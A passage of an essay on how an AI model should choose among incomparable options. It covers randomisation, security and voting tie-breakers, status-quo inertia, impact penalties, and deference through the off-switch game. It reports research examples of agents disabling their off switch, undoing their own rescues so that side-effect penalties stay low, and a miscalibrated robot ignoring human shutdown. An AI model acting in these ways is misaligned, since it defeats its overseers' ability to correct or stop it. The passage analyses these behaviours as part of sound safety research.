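Choosing by chance is riskier when the agent does it repeatedly. Danan's *Randomization vs. Selection* (2010) shows that an agent which systematically randomises between options it can't compare may make a series of decisions that loses it money. Deliberately selecting one of the options avoids the loss. The ice creams from the small-improvement test show how this could happen. Someone holding mint with chocolate chips is offered pistachio in exchange, and then plain mint in exchange for the pistachio. If they toss a coin to decide on each offer, they have a one-in-four chance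 of ending up with plain mint, which is worse than what they started with. If pistachio and mint with chips were exactly tied, they would refuse the second swap, because pistachio would then be better than plain mint.

Randomising can be a bad policy even for an agent that will make only one decision, if it doesn't yet know which decision it will face. Suppose the assistant will see one of two equally likely menus. Both offer A and a safe setting, which is worth 0.4 on one menu and 0.6 on the other. Since p = P(E) may be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, maximality and E-admissibility permit both options on each menu.

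| Policy | Average value |
|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin on either menu | 0.5p + 0.25 |
| Take A over 0.4, but take 0.6 over A | 0.5p + 0.30 |

The coin is worse by 0.05 whatever p is, because it makes the assistant take 0.4 instead of A as often as it takes 0.6 instead of A, which makes no sense at any probability of E.

Pettigrew and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. If the agent treats the state of the world as completely independent of which decision it will face, the only policies that E-admissibility permits are those that maximise expected utility under one distribution from the credal set, the same one for every decision. Maximality permits only these policies too, provided that the agent has precise probabilities over a sufficiently broad range of possible decisions. Randomising among the permitted options usually fails this test. (It passes when the agent knows that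 it will face only A and B, because the two are level when P(E) is 0.5.)

It seems better to use chance only once. The agent could draw a distribution from its credal set and use it to settle every later choice, which would make its tie-breaking arbitrary but coordinated. Pettigrew and colleagues wonder how much such an agent differs from one that adopts a single distribution its evidence allows. They also concede that someone might see no value in coordinating with decisions that never come up. For example, if the assistant gets the menu with 0.6 and takes A, it isn't obvious why it should care what it would have done with the other menu.

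### Security as a second test

Levi combined E-admissibility with further tests, arranged in tiers. An option must first be E-admissible. The agent then compares the remaining options by how secure they are. Later tiers cannot reinstate an option that failed an earlier one.

If security means lower expectation, A and B tie at 0.25 and the second rule does not decide between them. But if the assistant can toss coins, every mixture of A and B is E-admissible, and Levi's test selects the fair coin because it is the most secure. The assistant then randomises to follow its second rule, rather than to break a tie that its rules left open.

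This depends on how one measures security. If security means the worst payoff after the coin has landed, A, B and the coin all score 0, so the test again doesn't favor any of them.

Strict tiers can also let a small change in an option's value have a large effect on the guarantee. If the coin is unavailable and C is worth 0.49, E-admissibility rejects C, and the assistant can guarantee at most 0.25. If C is worth 0.50, it becomes E-admissible and wins easily on security, which doubles the guarantee to 0.50.

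Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, propose a compromise that makes this less abrupt. As under maximality, an option may pass by being at least as good as each rival under a different distribution, but these distributions must be no more than ε apart. Someone still has to choose ε. With C worth 0.4, C is at least as good as A when P(E) is at most 0.4, and at least as good as B when P(E) is at least 0.6. If we measure distance by the difference in P(E), C passes only when ε is at least 0.2. With C worth 0.49, an ε of 0.02 is enough.

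### Strong maximality

Richard Bradley (not the Bradley who defends maximality as a necessary condition) proposes another refinement, strong maximality, in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* explains it in two steps. The agent first eliminates any option to which it prefers some alternative. It then eliminates any remaining option that it values exactly as much as one it has eliminated.

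Strong maximality doesn't narrow the choice among A, B and C. The assistant prefers none of them to any other, so the first step eliminates nothing, and therefore the second doesn't either. When preferences come from comparing expected utilities across a credal set, strong maximality never eliminates more options than ordinary maximality. If X has the same expected utility as Y under every distribution in the set, and Y+ has a higher one than Y under every distribution, then Y+ also beats X under every distribution, and ordinary maximality has already removed X.

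Strong maximality is useful when the agent's list of preferences is incomplete. Suppose the client has told the assistant that settings X and Y are equally good and that Y+ is better than Y, but nobody has compared X with Y+. Ordinary maximality keeps X, but strong maximality removes it, which is surely what the client would want. Richard Bradley's rule requires only Suzumura consistency, which forbids any cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better.

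*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* extends the rule to whole plans. Among the plans that are acceptable now, the agent avoids any that was previously worse than another of them. This breaks some ties without making the agent act against a preference. If several plans remain, the agent picks one arbitrarily.

### Counting and weighing distributions

Levi (1982) notes in *Conflict and Social Agency* that writers since Plato have compared individual and group decisions. If a credal set is like a committee, an obvious way to break a tie is to have its members vote.

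Jansen and colleagues similarly propose measuring the size of the part of the credal set for which an option is best, using either the greatest distance across that part or the size of the largest cube of a certain kind that fits inside it. With only two states, we can use the width of the range of probabilities for which the option is best. Three of Troffaes's six bets on a coin are E-admissible when the chance of heads is between 0.28 and 0.7.

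| Bet | Best when the chance of heads is | Width | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 4 on heads, 0 on tails | 0.67 to 0.70 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| 2: 0 on heads, 4 on tails | 0.28 to 0.40 | 0.12 | 1.20 |
| 3: 3 on heads, 2 on tails | 0.40 to 0.67 | 0.27 | 2.28 |

Bet 3 wins on both width and Levi's security test. I think most people would prefer it too, but a coin toss or an alphabetical convention would often select a different bet. When the permitted options differ this much in quality, choosing without comparing them ignores useful information.

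The server settings are a harder case. A is best from 0.5 to 0.75 and B is best from 0.25 to 0.5, so they also tie on width. Any rule that treats the two traffic patterns alike must leave A and B tied, because swapping the patterns turns A into B and B into A. The assistant still has to pick or randomise.

Width also depends on the scale. Expressed as odds, the same range for E runs from 1/3 to 3. B is best up to odds of 1, a width of about 0.67, and A is best from 1 to 3, a width of 2, so A wins by three to one. If we use the odds against E instead, B wins by the same margin. The assistant's evidence is the same in each case, so a vote of this kind needs a reason for preferring one scale.

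Giving each distribution a weight avoids the problem of scale, but only because the weights settle it in advance. The weighted average of an option's expected utilities is

Σ w(p) E_p(f)

which is just the expected utility of f under the averaged distribution. The committee has in effect elected one member and gone home. With symmetrical weights, that member gives E a probability of 0.5, and A and B tie exactly.

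An older rule, from the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann, mixes trust in a single distribution π with caution about the worst outcome:

α E_π(f) + (1 − α) min f(ω)

Here α is the agent's trust in π, from 0 to 1. If π gives E a probability of 0.5, A and B each score 0.5α and C scores 0.4. An assistant choosing among all three therefore keeps C unless its trust is above 0.8. Jansen and colleagues point out that this rule is Gamma-maximin with a credal set that mixes π with every other distribution in fixed proportions.

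### Chance when the stakes are high

Many people accept a coin toss for choosing between tins of soup but recoil from using one for anything serious. The economist Robert Aumann, whom Icard quotes, found it hard to accept that serious people would base important decisions on a coin toss. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) discusses hard cases, where each option has reasons behind it but those reasons don't settle the choice. Arbitrary picking seems wrong in these cases, though it doesn't with the soup. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit argues that standard decision theory mainly suits decisions of middling size, and that very small decisions and life-changing ones both need separate treatment.

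When the stakes are high, an agent should look harder for a reason to prefer one option. If the wrong setting would take a hospital's server offline, the assistant should gather more traffic data before tossing a coin. But if it still finds no reason to prefer A or B, the high stakes don't favour either one.

Institutions use lotteries for some important choices. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, report that explicit randomisation is gaining ground in areas where evaluations are prone to error, such as peer review and hiring, but that current schemes are ad hoc. Shao (2025), in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*, argues that random devices have a psychological benefit that other arbitrary methods lack. That benefit gives people a reason to use coins, but it doesn't give a server assistant one.

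An agent should be careful, though, about assuming that its principal would be content with a coin toss. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. One group of 62 participants could answer that a coin should decide, while another 60 had to name one of the patients. If undecided people choose at random when forced, the two groups' answers should match once the coin-flip answers are split evenly between the patients, but they didn't match. So people who say "flip a coin" may still lean one way when they have to choose, and an agent that flips a coin for them can get a different result from the one they would have chosen.

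### What a complete ranking takes away

A second rule that ranks every option has a different problem. The assistant used a credal set because its evidence didn't support one probability for E. If it then ranks every option by an averaged distribution, it acts exactly as if it had believed that distribution all along. Thoma (2026) raises a related worry that a precise model of human choice may represent somebody as having a definite attitude when they don't have one.

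Pettigrew and colleagues have a partial answer. An agent can act as if it had a single distribution, to coordinate its choices, without believing that this distribution is the right one. Its judgments about which options to reject still come from the whole credal set. This makes a difference to a client if the assistant reports those judgments. "A and B were both acceptable, and I applied B because of a tie-breaking rule" tells the client that A was also acceptable, which "B was best" would hide.

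The difference is much harder to see in the assistant's behaviour. If the prize for B rises from 1 to 1.01, E-admissibility still permits A, but Levi's security test now selects B every time. The choice set still shows the gap, but the assistant now behaves as if A and B had been exactly tied and the extra 0.01 had broken the tie. An assistant that tosses a fair coin between its permitted settings still applies A half the time. This is a defect if only the extra 0.01 matters, but it may be an advantage if one of the options is for the assistant to be shut down.

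## Doing nothing or keeping the status quo

An assistant that can't tell whether A or B is better could leave the client's server as it is. It then doesn't have to choose at random or use a second ranking of the settings, and it avoids changes that its evidence doesn't clearly support. Economists have studied rules of this kind since the 1980s, and AI safety researchers have used inaction in several designs for cautious agents.

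### Bewley's inertia assumption

Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, removed the completeness axiom from the standard theory, which leaves some pairs of options unranked. To settle what the agent does in those cases, Bewley added an *inertia assumption*: there is a status quo, and the agent accepts an alternative only if it prefers it to the status quo. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) gives the formal definition of such preferences. Option f is at least as good as option g when

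min [E_p(f) − E_p(g)] ≥ 0, taking the minimum over all p in K

The agent gives up the status quo only for an option that is better under every probability distribution in its credal set. In the server example, neither A nor B meets this condition against the status quo, C, so the assistant leaves the server alone.

Inertia differs from caution, even though Gamma-maximin also picks C here. The two rules agree only because C is worth the same whatever the traffic does. Suppose an earlier administrator had already applied A, and C were an ordinary setting that the assistant could switch to. Inertia would keep A, because C is better only when P(E) is below 0.4. Gamma-maximin would switch to C, because A's lower expectation is 0.25, which is less than C's.

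People sometimes keep the status quo too. *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion* (Ortoleva, 2008) describes an experiment in which Roca and colleagues gave people one bet from an Ellsberg-type problem and offered to exchange it for another. The participants tended to keep the bet they had, even when its odds were unknown and the other bet's odds were known.

*Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) calls Bewley's test demanding, because the new option has to be better under every distribution. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) has a stricter test, in which the worst case for the new option has to beat the best case for the old one. Suppose the server runs A and a vendor offers the same setting with a guaranteed bonus of 0.1. The offer is better under every distribution, so Bewley's agent accepts it. An agent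 using the stricter test keeps plain A until the bonus exceeds 0.5, because A might be worth 0.75 and the new version only 0.25 plus the bonus. The stricter test may describe people who find it hard to compare options one state at a time, but it would be a poor rule for an assistant.

### When several options beat the status quo

Whereas Bewley added inertia to incomplete preferences, Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), in *Rational choice with status quo bias*, started from people's choices and asked what preferences would explain a bias towards the status quo. According to Ortoleva, a person in their model gives up the status quo only for something that scores higher on several utility functions at once. This suits the client who cares about speed and privacy but can't weigh one against the other. The assistant would change the server only if doing so improved one without harming the other. In their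 later paper, *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (2013), a person considers only some options, depending on what they already have, and picks the one with the highest utility.

Inertia alone doesn't determine which alternative an agent should take when several are better than the status quo. In Ortoleva's example, someone whose status quo is eating pet food could go to a French or an Italian restaurant instead. Both are clearly better, but the status quo gives no basis for choosing between them. Ortoleva's solution is to rank them as if there were no status quo. One version of the model does this with a single distribution from inside the credal set, and another compares worst cases over a smaller set of distributions.

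The same thing happens if the server is working badly enough. If C were worth 0.1, A and B would both be better under every distribution, and the assistant would again have to choose between them.

### A committee with vetoes

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) illustrates inertia with an agent that prefers any topping to plain cheese pizza, and prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. The agent won't swap pepperoni for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni, whereas an indifferent agent would make either swap for free.

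Wentworth describes this agent as a committee that must agree unanimously before anything changes. If one member prefers pepperoni and the other prefers mushroom, each can veto a swap. Any set of preferences over finitely many options can be represented by such a committee, provided the preferences contain no cycles. For a credal set, the members are the distributions. Any one member can block a change, whereas in the committee picture of E-admissibility an option is permissible if any one member supports it.

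Vetoes can block changes that would benefit everyone. Because of this, Wentworth later withdrew part of the argument, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with David Lorell. The new example has two members, John and David, with the following utilities.

| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose half the time they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, and the other half they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. If they use their vetoes, they keep what they have, and David averages 2 and John 1.5. If they agree beforehand to accept both swaps, David averages 2.5 and John 2. When one offer is more common than the other, they can use a random device to decide how often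 each gives up his veto.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them. Their argument assumes, among other things, that the members agree about which offers are likely to come up. Whether inertia also protects an agent from losing money over a series of trades is a separate dispute.

A single decision about the server can have the same problem. A committee member who thinks P(E) is 0.25 vetoes A, and one who thinks it is 0.75 vetoes B. Both would accept a fair coin toss between A and B, which is better than C under every distribution. So under inertia, the agent leaves the server alone only if it can't toss a coin. The members' agreement to the toss must also bind them afterwards, because the first member would otherwise veto A if the coin selected it.

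### Why inaction appeals to safety researchers

The best argument for inaction is that it keeps an agent's doubts from having new effects. If the assistant is wrong about the traffic, or its credal set is poorly chosen, the client still has the server they had yesterday. If the assistant instead uses a coin toss or a second rule to pick an option, it may make a change that somebody has to find and undo.

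The status quo may also be better than it looks to an agent that knows little about it. Gilboa and Wang (2017), in *On Deciding When to Decide*, point out that a default can carry information. If the people who design a pension form set the default to the most common choice, an employee who knows little about pensions may do well to accept it. This can go wrong if everyone copies a bad default.

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue more broadly that people have spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves and continue to improve it. People also evolved to suit the world, which is why they can live on the oxygen in the air. In the paper's simulation, people move gradually towards a square they like on a 48-by-48 grid. Deploying no agent is worth about 7.8, of which about 4.1 comes from the position people have already reached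 and 3.7 from their further progress. A course of events unrelated to anyone's preferences is worth 0.

The grid is a toy example, and the exact numbers depend on its setup, but it shows why an arbitrary change to a human environment is more likely to do harm than good. Marklund and colleagues count an agent's performance as harmful if its value is lower than that of deploying no agent. An agent that truly changed nothing would have exactly the same value as no agent.

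People also keep things as they are for bad reasons. *Status quo bias in decision making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) found that people stick with the status quo disproportionately often, both in experiments and in university staff's real choices of health and retirement plans. An existing arrangement may have survived only because nobody reviewed it.

### No-op baselines and the pessimistic agent

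Earlier safety research used inaction mainly as a baseline for measuring side effects. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) credits Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) with the proposal to compare an agent's effects with what would have happened if it had done nothing. The agent then gets a lower reward the further it moves the world from that baseline:

reward = task reward − β × distance from the baseline

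The number β sets how heavily side effects count. To calculate the baseline, researchers often give the agent a *no-op*, an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

The choice of baseline mattered a good deal. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tested three baselines, including the agent's starting state, in small grid worlds. In one world, a sushi restaurant with a conveyor belt, some agents with the starting-state baseline took a dish off the belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating it would have irreversibly changed the starting state.

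Comparing the world with one in which the agent had never acted fixed this but caused a different problem. An agent whose job was to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt took it off, collected the reward and then put it back to break, since the vase would have broken without the agent. The third baseline asks what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. It avoided both problems, although the agent then has to simulate the future to catch delayed effects. (In a further test, some penalties based on never having acted led the agent to disable its off switch.)

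Krakovna and colleagues also found a case where a no-op is a poor baseline. If a car is on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so an agent judged against that outcome would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. They suggest that following the road would be a better baseline, but say that it is hard to define such a baseline for every task.

An impact penalty is stronger than inertia, which applies only when the agent can't establish that a change is better. The penalty discourages side effects even when the agent is sure they are worthwhile. Both depend on a good definition of doing nothing. Later work on impact measures has mostly changed how they measure distance. One measure is based on which states the agent can still reach, and another on how well it could still pursue various goals. *Low impact agency* (2023) treats these two measures as members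 of one family.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that doesn't need a no-op. The agent takes just enough of its most probable models of the world to cover, say, 95% of its beliefs. It then chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest, much as Gamma-maximin would. If a mentor seems likely to do considerably better, the agent lets the mentor choose.

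Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with a probability as high as the designer likes, never be the first to cause an event of a given class. If nobody has ever wiped the client's server, for example, the agent probably won't either, even if no one thought to forbid it. The agent can ask a mentor for help, and the mentor may still do something unprecedented. The agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero. The ideal version requires far too much computation to run.

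The agent in this proof respects precedent, which can be quite different from doing nothing. For example, stopping a car in the fast lane may be unprecedented.

A much simpler method for language models is to let them quit. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested this with 12 models in 144 simulated tasks where the user's instructions left out something important. When the prompt listed situations in which the model must quit, safety rose by an average of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. When the prompt said only that the model could quit, safety rose by 0.17. Bonagiri and colleagues attribute the difference to a "compulsion to act".

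These results are encouraging, but helpfulness started at an average of only about 1 out of 3, so it had little room to fall. GPT-4o's helpfulness fell by 0.31. The models also explained their concerns when they quit, and in the main example, where a user wants to give Alice Smith delivery access, the agent asks for clarification. Some of the value of quitting may therefore come from asking the user rather than from inaction.

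### Inaction has effects too

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that all 19 open-weight models in its tests had a bias for action, typically acting at the first opportunity instead of gathering more information. But it notes that when a user asks an agent to dispatch firefighters, refusing could be one of the least safe responses. If the agent can't decide which of two fire stations is better, it is safer to send firefighters from either one than to send none.

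Doing nothing is a decision, though this isn't always obvious. Benavoli and colleagues describe a customer service agent that can refund a customer, decline to refund them immediately, or ask them to send the product back for inspection. If the agent doesn't reply, it has in effect turned the customer down, at least for now. If the product is faulty, the agent has only moved the cost from the company to the customer by being cautious.

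Inaction can also prevent an agent from learning. Manski, in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, warns that institutions which defer to the status quo may never find out whether an innovation works, and considers trying different options on different people as a remedy. Suppose the assistant looks after ten servers that all face the same traffic. If it applies inertia to each server separately, it will leave all ten alone, for a total value of 4. Splitting them evenly between A and B guarantees a total of 5 and also shows which setting suits the traffic. Inertia permits this split because it beats the status quo under every distribution, but the assistant has to consider the servers together to find it.

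### When there is no clear status quo

Thornley objects that some sets of options have no obvious status quo. For example, if the assistant has to choose A or B before a new server will run, there is no earlier setting to keep. Thornley instead defines a lack of preference as a tendency to choose at random, which works for any set of options.

If the status quo is the blank server, inertia again leaves the choice between A and B open, because a blank server is useless to the client and both options are better. Treating whichever option the assistant happened to load first as the status quo would settle the choice, but this amounts to choosing by list order.

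Whoever sets the status quo has a lot of influence. A vendor who ships the server with A already installed has nearly decided the outcome, because B would have to pay more than three times as much as A to be better across the whole credal set. The client may never have chosen A and might not want it to have this advantage.

### When the decision rule excludes inaction

An assistant that uses maximality can use inertia as a tie-breaker, because inertia keeps the status quo only when maximality permits it.

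This isn't true of E-admissibility, which permits only A and B when C is worth 0.4. An assistant that chooses C anyway and leaves the server alone is letting its default override its decision rule, rather than using the default to break a tie.

Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the assistant must be able to name a better setting before it rejects C. Maximality requires this, but E-admissibility does not.

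If the client dislikes unrequested changes, the assistant can favour inaction more transparently by including that preference in the value of C. Adding 0.1 is enough to make C E-admissible. The client can then see how much weight the assistant gives to leaving things alone, and can ask for more or less. Inertia can't be adjusted this way. If the assistant can't toss a coin or mix settings across servers, inertia keeps C even if C is worth only 0.26.

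### Three readings of "do nothing"

Suppose the assistant is moving the client's website to a new server. It has taken the site offline and copied half the files, and it plans to use setting A. New traffic data then make it unsure whether B would be better. A and B have the same values as before. Restoring the old server is worth 0.35 because it wastes the work done so far. Staying offline is worth 0.

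An instruction to do nothing when in doubt could mean that the assistant should stop acting, continue with its current plan, or return to a safe state. If we ignore coin tosses, Bewley's test gives a different result for each.

| Reading | Default result | Value of the default | Options that beat it under every distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | The site stays offline | 0 | A, B and restoring the old server |
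| Continue the current plan | The site runs with A | 0.25 to 0.75 | None |
| Return to a safe state | The old server runs again | 0.35 | None |

Taking no action is the easiest reading to program and clearly the worst here, because the client's site stays down until somebody notices. Bewley's test would at least rule out doing nothing, but it doesn't determine which of the three alternatives the assistant should take. If the assistant then compared worst cases, it would restore the old server.

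Continuing with the plan gets the site running again and is sensible if the client approved A. But if the assistant picked A arbitrarily when it wrote the plan, the only reason to favor A now is that the assistant picked it first. This reading is also risky if the new data suggest a problem with the whole plan, not just the choice of setting.

Returning to a safe state guarantees the most, but it takes more work than "do nothing" suggests. The assistant has to send new commands, which may fail. Someone also has to decide in advance what counts as safe and keep a working backup. Even then, restoring the old server could erase changes other people have made since the move began, which is the sushi problem again. Some steps, such as sending an email to every customer, cannot be undone.

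Before the assistant took the site offline, doing nothing would have had the same result as returning to a safe state, because the old server was still running. The assistant should therefore look for choices it can't settle, such as the one between A and B, before it starts a job that would cause problems if interrupted.

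## Handing the choice to a principal

An assistant that spots an unsettled choice before it starts work has time to ask the client about it. The client may know something the assistant doesn't, and has to live with the result. But questions take up the client's time, and the client's answer may be wrong.

### Two ways to use a question

*Deference* means proposing or listing options and letting the principal decide. An agent can use it as a tie-breaker, applying its decision rule to A, B and C and asking only if the rule permits more than one. Or it can treat "ask the client" as a fourth option with its own value and apply the rule to all four.

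An assistant that asks only to break ties behaves differently from one that weighs the value of an answer against what is lost by asking. Suppose better data put P(E) between 0.55 and 0.9. A is then the only permitted setting, so the first assistant applies it without asking. Yet A may be worth as little as 0.55, and a client who knows the traffic could raise that to 1 with a one-word answer. The same assistant would ask the client to choose between two names for the same setting, because it ignores what the answer is worth. The second assistant avoids both mistakes, but it has to estimate how good the answer will be and how much is lost by asking.

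### The off-switch game

The standard model of deference as an option comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action that has utility U for a human. It wants to maximise the human's utility but doesn't know U, while the human does. The robot moves first and can do one of three things:

- act at once, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
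- propose the action and wait, after which the human either lets it go ahead (worth U) or switches the robot off (worth 0)

A rational human stops the action exactly when U is negative, so waiting is worth U when U is positive and 0 when U is negative.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob can tell, the booking's utility for Alice is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60.

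1. Booking at once is worth 10, the midpoint of the range.
2. Doing nothing is worth 0.
3. If Rob asks, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average.
4. Alice refuses with probability 0.4, and the result is worth 0.
5. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

The extra 8 comes from the bad bookings that Alice would stop. They have a probability of 0.4 and would cost 20 on average.

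Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this works for any belief about U. If the human is rational, the advantage of asking over the robot's best alternative is

Δ = min { E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }

The first term is what the robot would lose by switching itself off when the action is good, and the second is what it would lose by acting when the action is bad. For the hotel, the terms are 18 and 8, so Δ is 8. Neither term can be negative, so asking is never worse than the alternatives. Asking is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability both to U being positive and to U being negative.

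Even a confident robot should ask before acting. If Rob estimates that a booking's value lies between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5.

The theorem assumes that the robot cares only about the human's utility, that the human knows U and answers accordingly, and that asking is free. It also assumes that the robot maximises expected utility with a single distribution. (Neth argues that agents with credal sets may not want the answer even when it costs nothing.)

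Waiting gains the robot something only if the human has reasons for pressing the switch. If the human pressed it at random, waiting would be worth a weighted average of U and 0, which can't exceed the larger of the two, so the robot would have no reason to leave itself open to being switched off.

The server assistant has two settings to choose from instead of one action to approve, but the reasoning is similar. If the client knows the traffic, asking always gets the better setting, which guessing does only some of the time.

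### When the answer may be wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. In their model of an imperfect human, the probability of letting the action go ahead is

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable human. Mistakes are common when little is at stake and rare when a lot is. Asking becomes more attractive as the robot grows less certain, and less attractive as the human grows less reliable. A robot that is certain of U has no reason to defer to a human who might err.

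Neth shows how little error it takes. Suppose that Alice's answer misrepresents her preference with probability ε, and that Rob's range is −10 to 90. Asking is then worth

0.9 × 45 × (1 − ε) − 0.1 × 5 × ε = 40.5 − 41ε

which falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. With Russell's original range, asking is worth 18 − 26ε, so Rob should ask unless Alice gets it wrong more than about 31% of the time. A small chance of error therefore mostly deters a robot that is already confident, which is worrying if its confidence is misplaced.

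Rob may also be willing to hear Alice's answer but not to follow it. At an error rate of 2%, following her answer is worth about 39.7, while hearing it and then deciding is worth 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for any belief about U and let the human's error rate depend on whether the action is good or bad. In their setting, asking beats acting when the expected losses the human would prevent exceed the expected gains the human would mistakenly block. A client who refuses everything blocks all the gains as well as preventing all the losses.

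A worse problem arises if the robot is wrong about what the human could possibly want. Carey (2017) gives an example in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) A safe path is worth 1, and a risky path is worth either 2 or −50, depending on the human's preferences. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which makes the robot value the risky path at 2 or 54 instead. The robot then takes the risky path whatever the human tells it, because both values are greater than 1. The result is a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average, which is more than the game's best outcome is worth.

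Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the faulty robot decides whether to follow it. Carey notes that mistaken starting beliefs about what the human wants (a mistaken prior) can cause the same trouble. This seems to me the most serious limit on the theorem, since people want an off switch largely for cases where the designers got something wrong. Carey would prefer shutdown to depend on a small module that engineers can verify separately.

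### Deferring whenever options tie

Carey also discusses deference as a tie-breaker, in a footnote. One proposal for making agents safe to switch off is to give them, when they shut down, exactly the reward they would expect from carrying on. The agent is then indifferent between the two, which leaves open what it will do. Carey raises the idea that it could defer to the human, but objects that the agent would be indifferent whenever it could shut down or its actions could change the probability of shutdown. It would therefore defer so often that there would be little point in giving it any autonomy.

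This is a good objection to combining deference with that kind of compensation, which creates exact ties everywhere. It is less damaging for the server assistant, whose ties come from a lack of evidence and become rarer as it collects data. But an assistant with very wide credal sets would still ask constantly. Its designers could narrow the sets so that it asks less often, but it would then have beliefs that its evidence doesn't support.

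### Learning what the human wants

The off-switch game assumes that the robot is uncertain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) and the longer paper that followed it also model how the robot learns. In a signalling game, a player with private information sends a message to a player without it. Here the message is a set of choices the human has made between pairs of options. The robot uses these choices to estimate the human's utilities and looks for a new option that might improve on the status quo. It can then apply the new option, keep the status quo, or let the human choose between them.

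Whether deferring is the robot's best move depends on its uncertainty and on the human's reliability.

| | Human never errs | Human sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| Robot is certain of the utilities | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is never best |
| Robot is uncertain | Deferring is always best | It depends on how uncertain the robot is and how often the human errs |

A robot that is certain about what the human wants learns nothing from the human's decision, so deferring can only add mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should not give a robot a model that produces only a single best estimate of what people want. They ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy choices. With a single best estimate, the robot never deferred. Three methods that tracked uncertainty differed in accuracy but led to broadly similar decisions.

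This adds to the cost of forcing people to rank options that they can't compare, which can make them look irrational. Suppose option x is 2 points better than the status quo on speed and 2 points worse on privacy, and the client gives speed a weight of w and privacy a weight of 1 − w. The overall difference is

2w − 2(1 − w) = 4w − 2

If w drifts between 0.4 and 0.6 from day to day, the difference moves between −0.4 and 0.4, and the client's answer changes with it. An option that is 2 points better on both counts stays 2 points ahead whatever the value of w. The robot treats the changes in the client's answer as errors, and if it ignores its own uncertainty, it will never defer.

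To allow for incomplete preferences, Benavoli and colleagues give the robot several utilities instead of one. Each payoff is then a vector, such as (speed, privacy), and one payoff dominates another if it is better on every utility. The human accepts the new option only if it dominates the status quo. Under this rule, deferring to a human who never errs is never dominated, whether or not the robot is uncertain. If the human errs and the robot is certain, deferring is always dominated.

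Calling deferral "never dominated" is a weaker claim than calling it "best". It means that deferring is one of the permitted options. Acting at once may be another, so the decision rule can leave open whether the robot should ask.

Averages can also hide a trade-off that the client would care about. Suppose the robot thinks x is equally likely to gain 10 on speed and lose 1 on privacy, or to lose 1 on speed and gain 10 on privacy. The client would keep the status quo in both cases, because x is worse on one count. But x gains an average of 4.5 on each count, so a robot that compares only averages would apply it without asking.

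Benavoli and colleagues compare a robot that proposes the option it expects to be the biggest improvement with one that proposes the option the human is most likely to accept. They call the second strategy "corporate" because it leads to many small proposals and many messages, which earn more money for companies that charge by use. A system that asks frequent questions therefore doesn't necessarily respect its user's judgment.

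### What a question costs

When sending a message carries a penalty, a robot that is certain of the human's utilities never defers, even to someone who never errs. An uncertain robot defers only if the expected improvement is at least as large as the penalty. In the hotel example, Rob should ask if the penalty to Alice is less than 8, but the more confident Rob should ask only if it is less than 0.5. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to keep their supervisory role should not penalise a robot for sending messages.

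The same calculation is simple for the server, where, as before, P(E) is between 0.25 and 0.75, C is worth 0.4, and there is no coin. Suppose the client knows which traffic pattern will occur, the assistant will apply whichever setting the client names, and asking reduces the payoff by c. The right setting is worth 1, so asking is worth 1 − c whatever the probability of E.

| Cost of asking | Value of asking | Maximality permits | E-admissibility permits | Gamma-maximin picks |
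|---|---|---|---|---|
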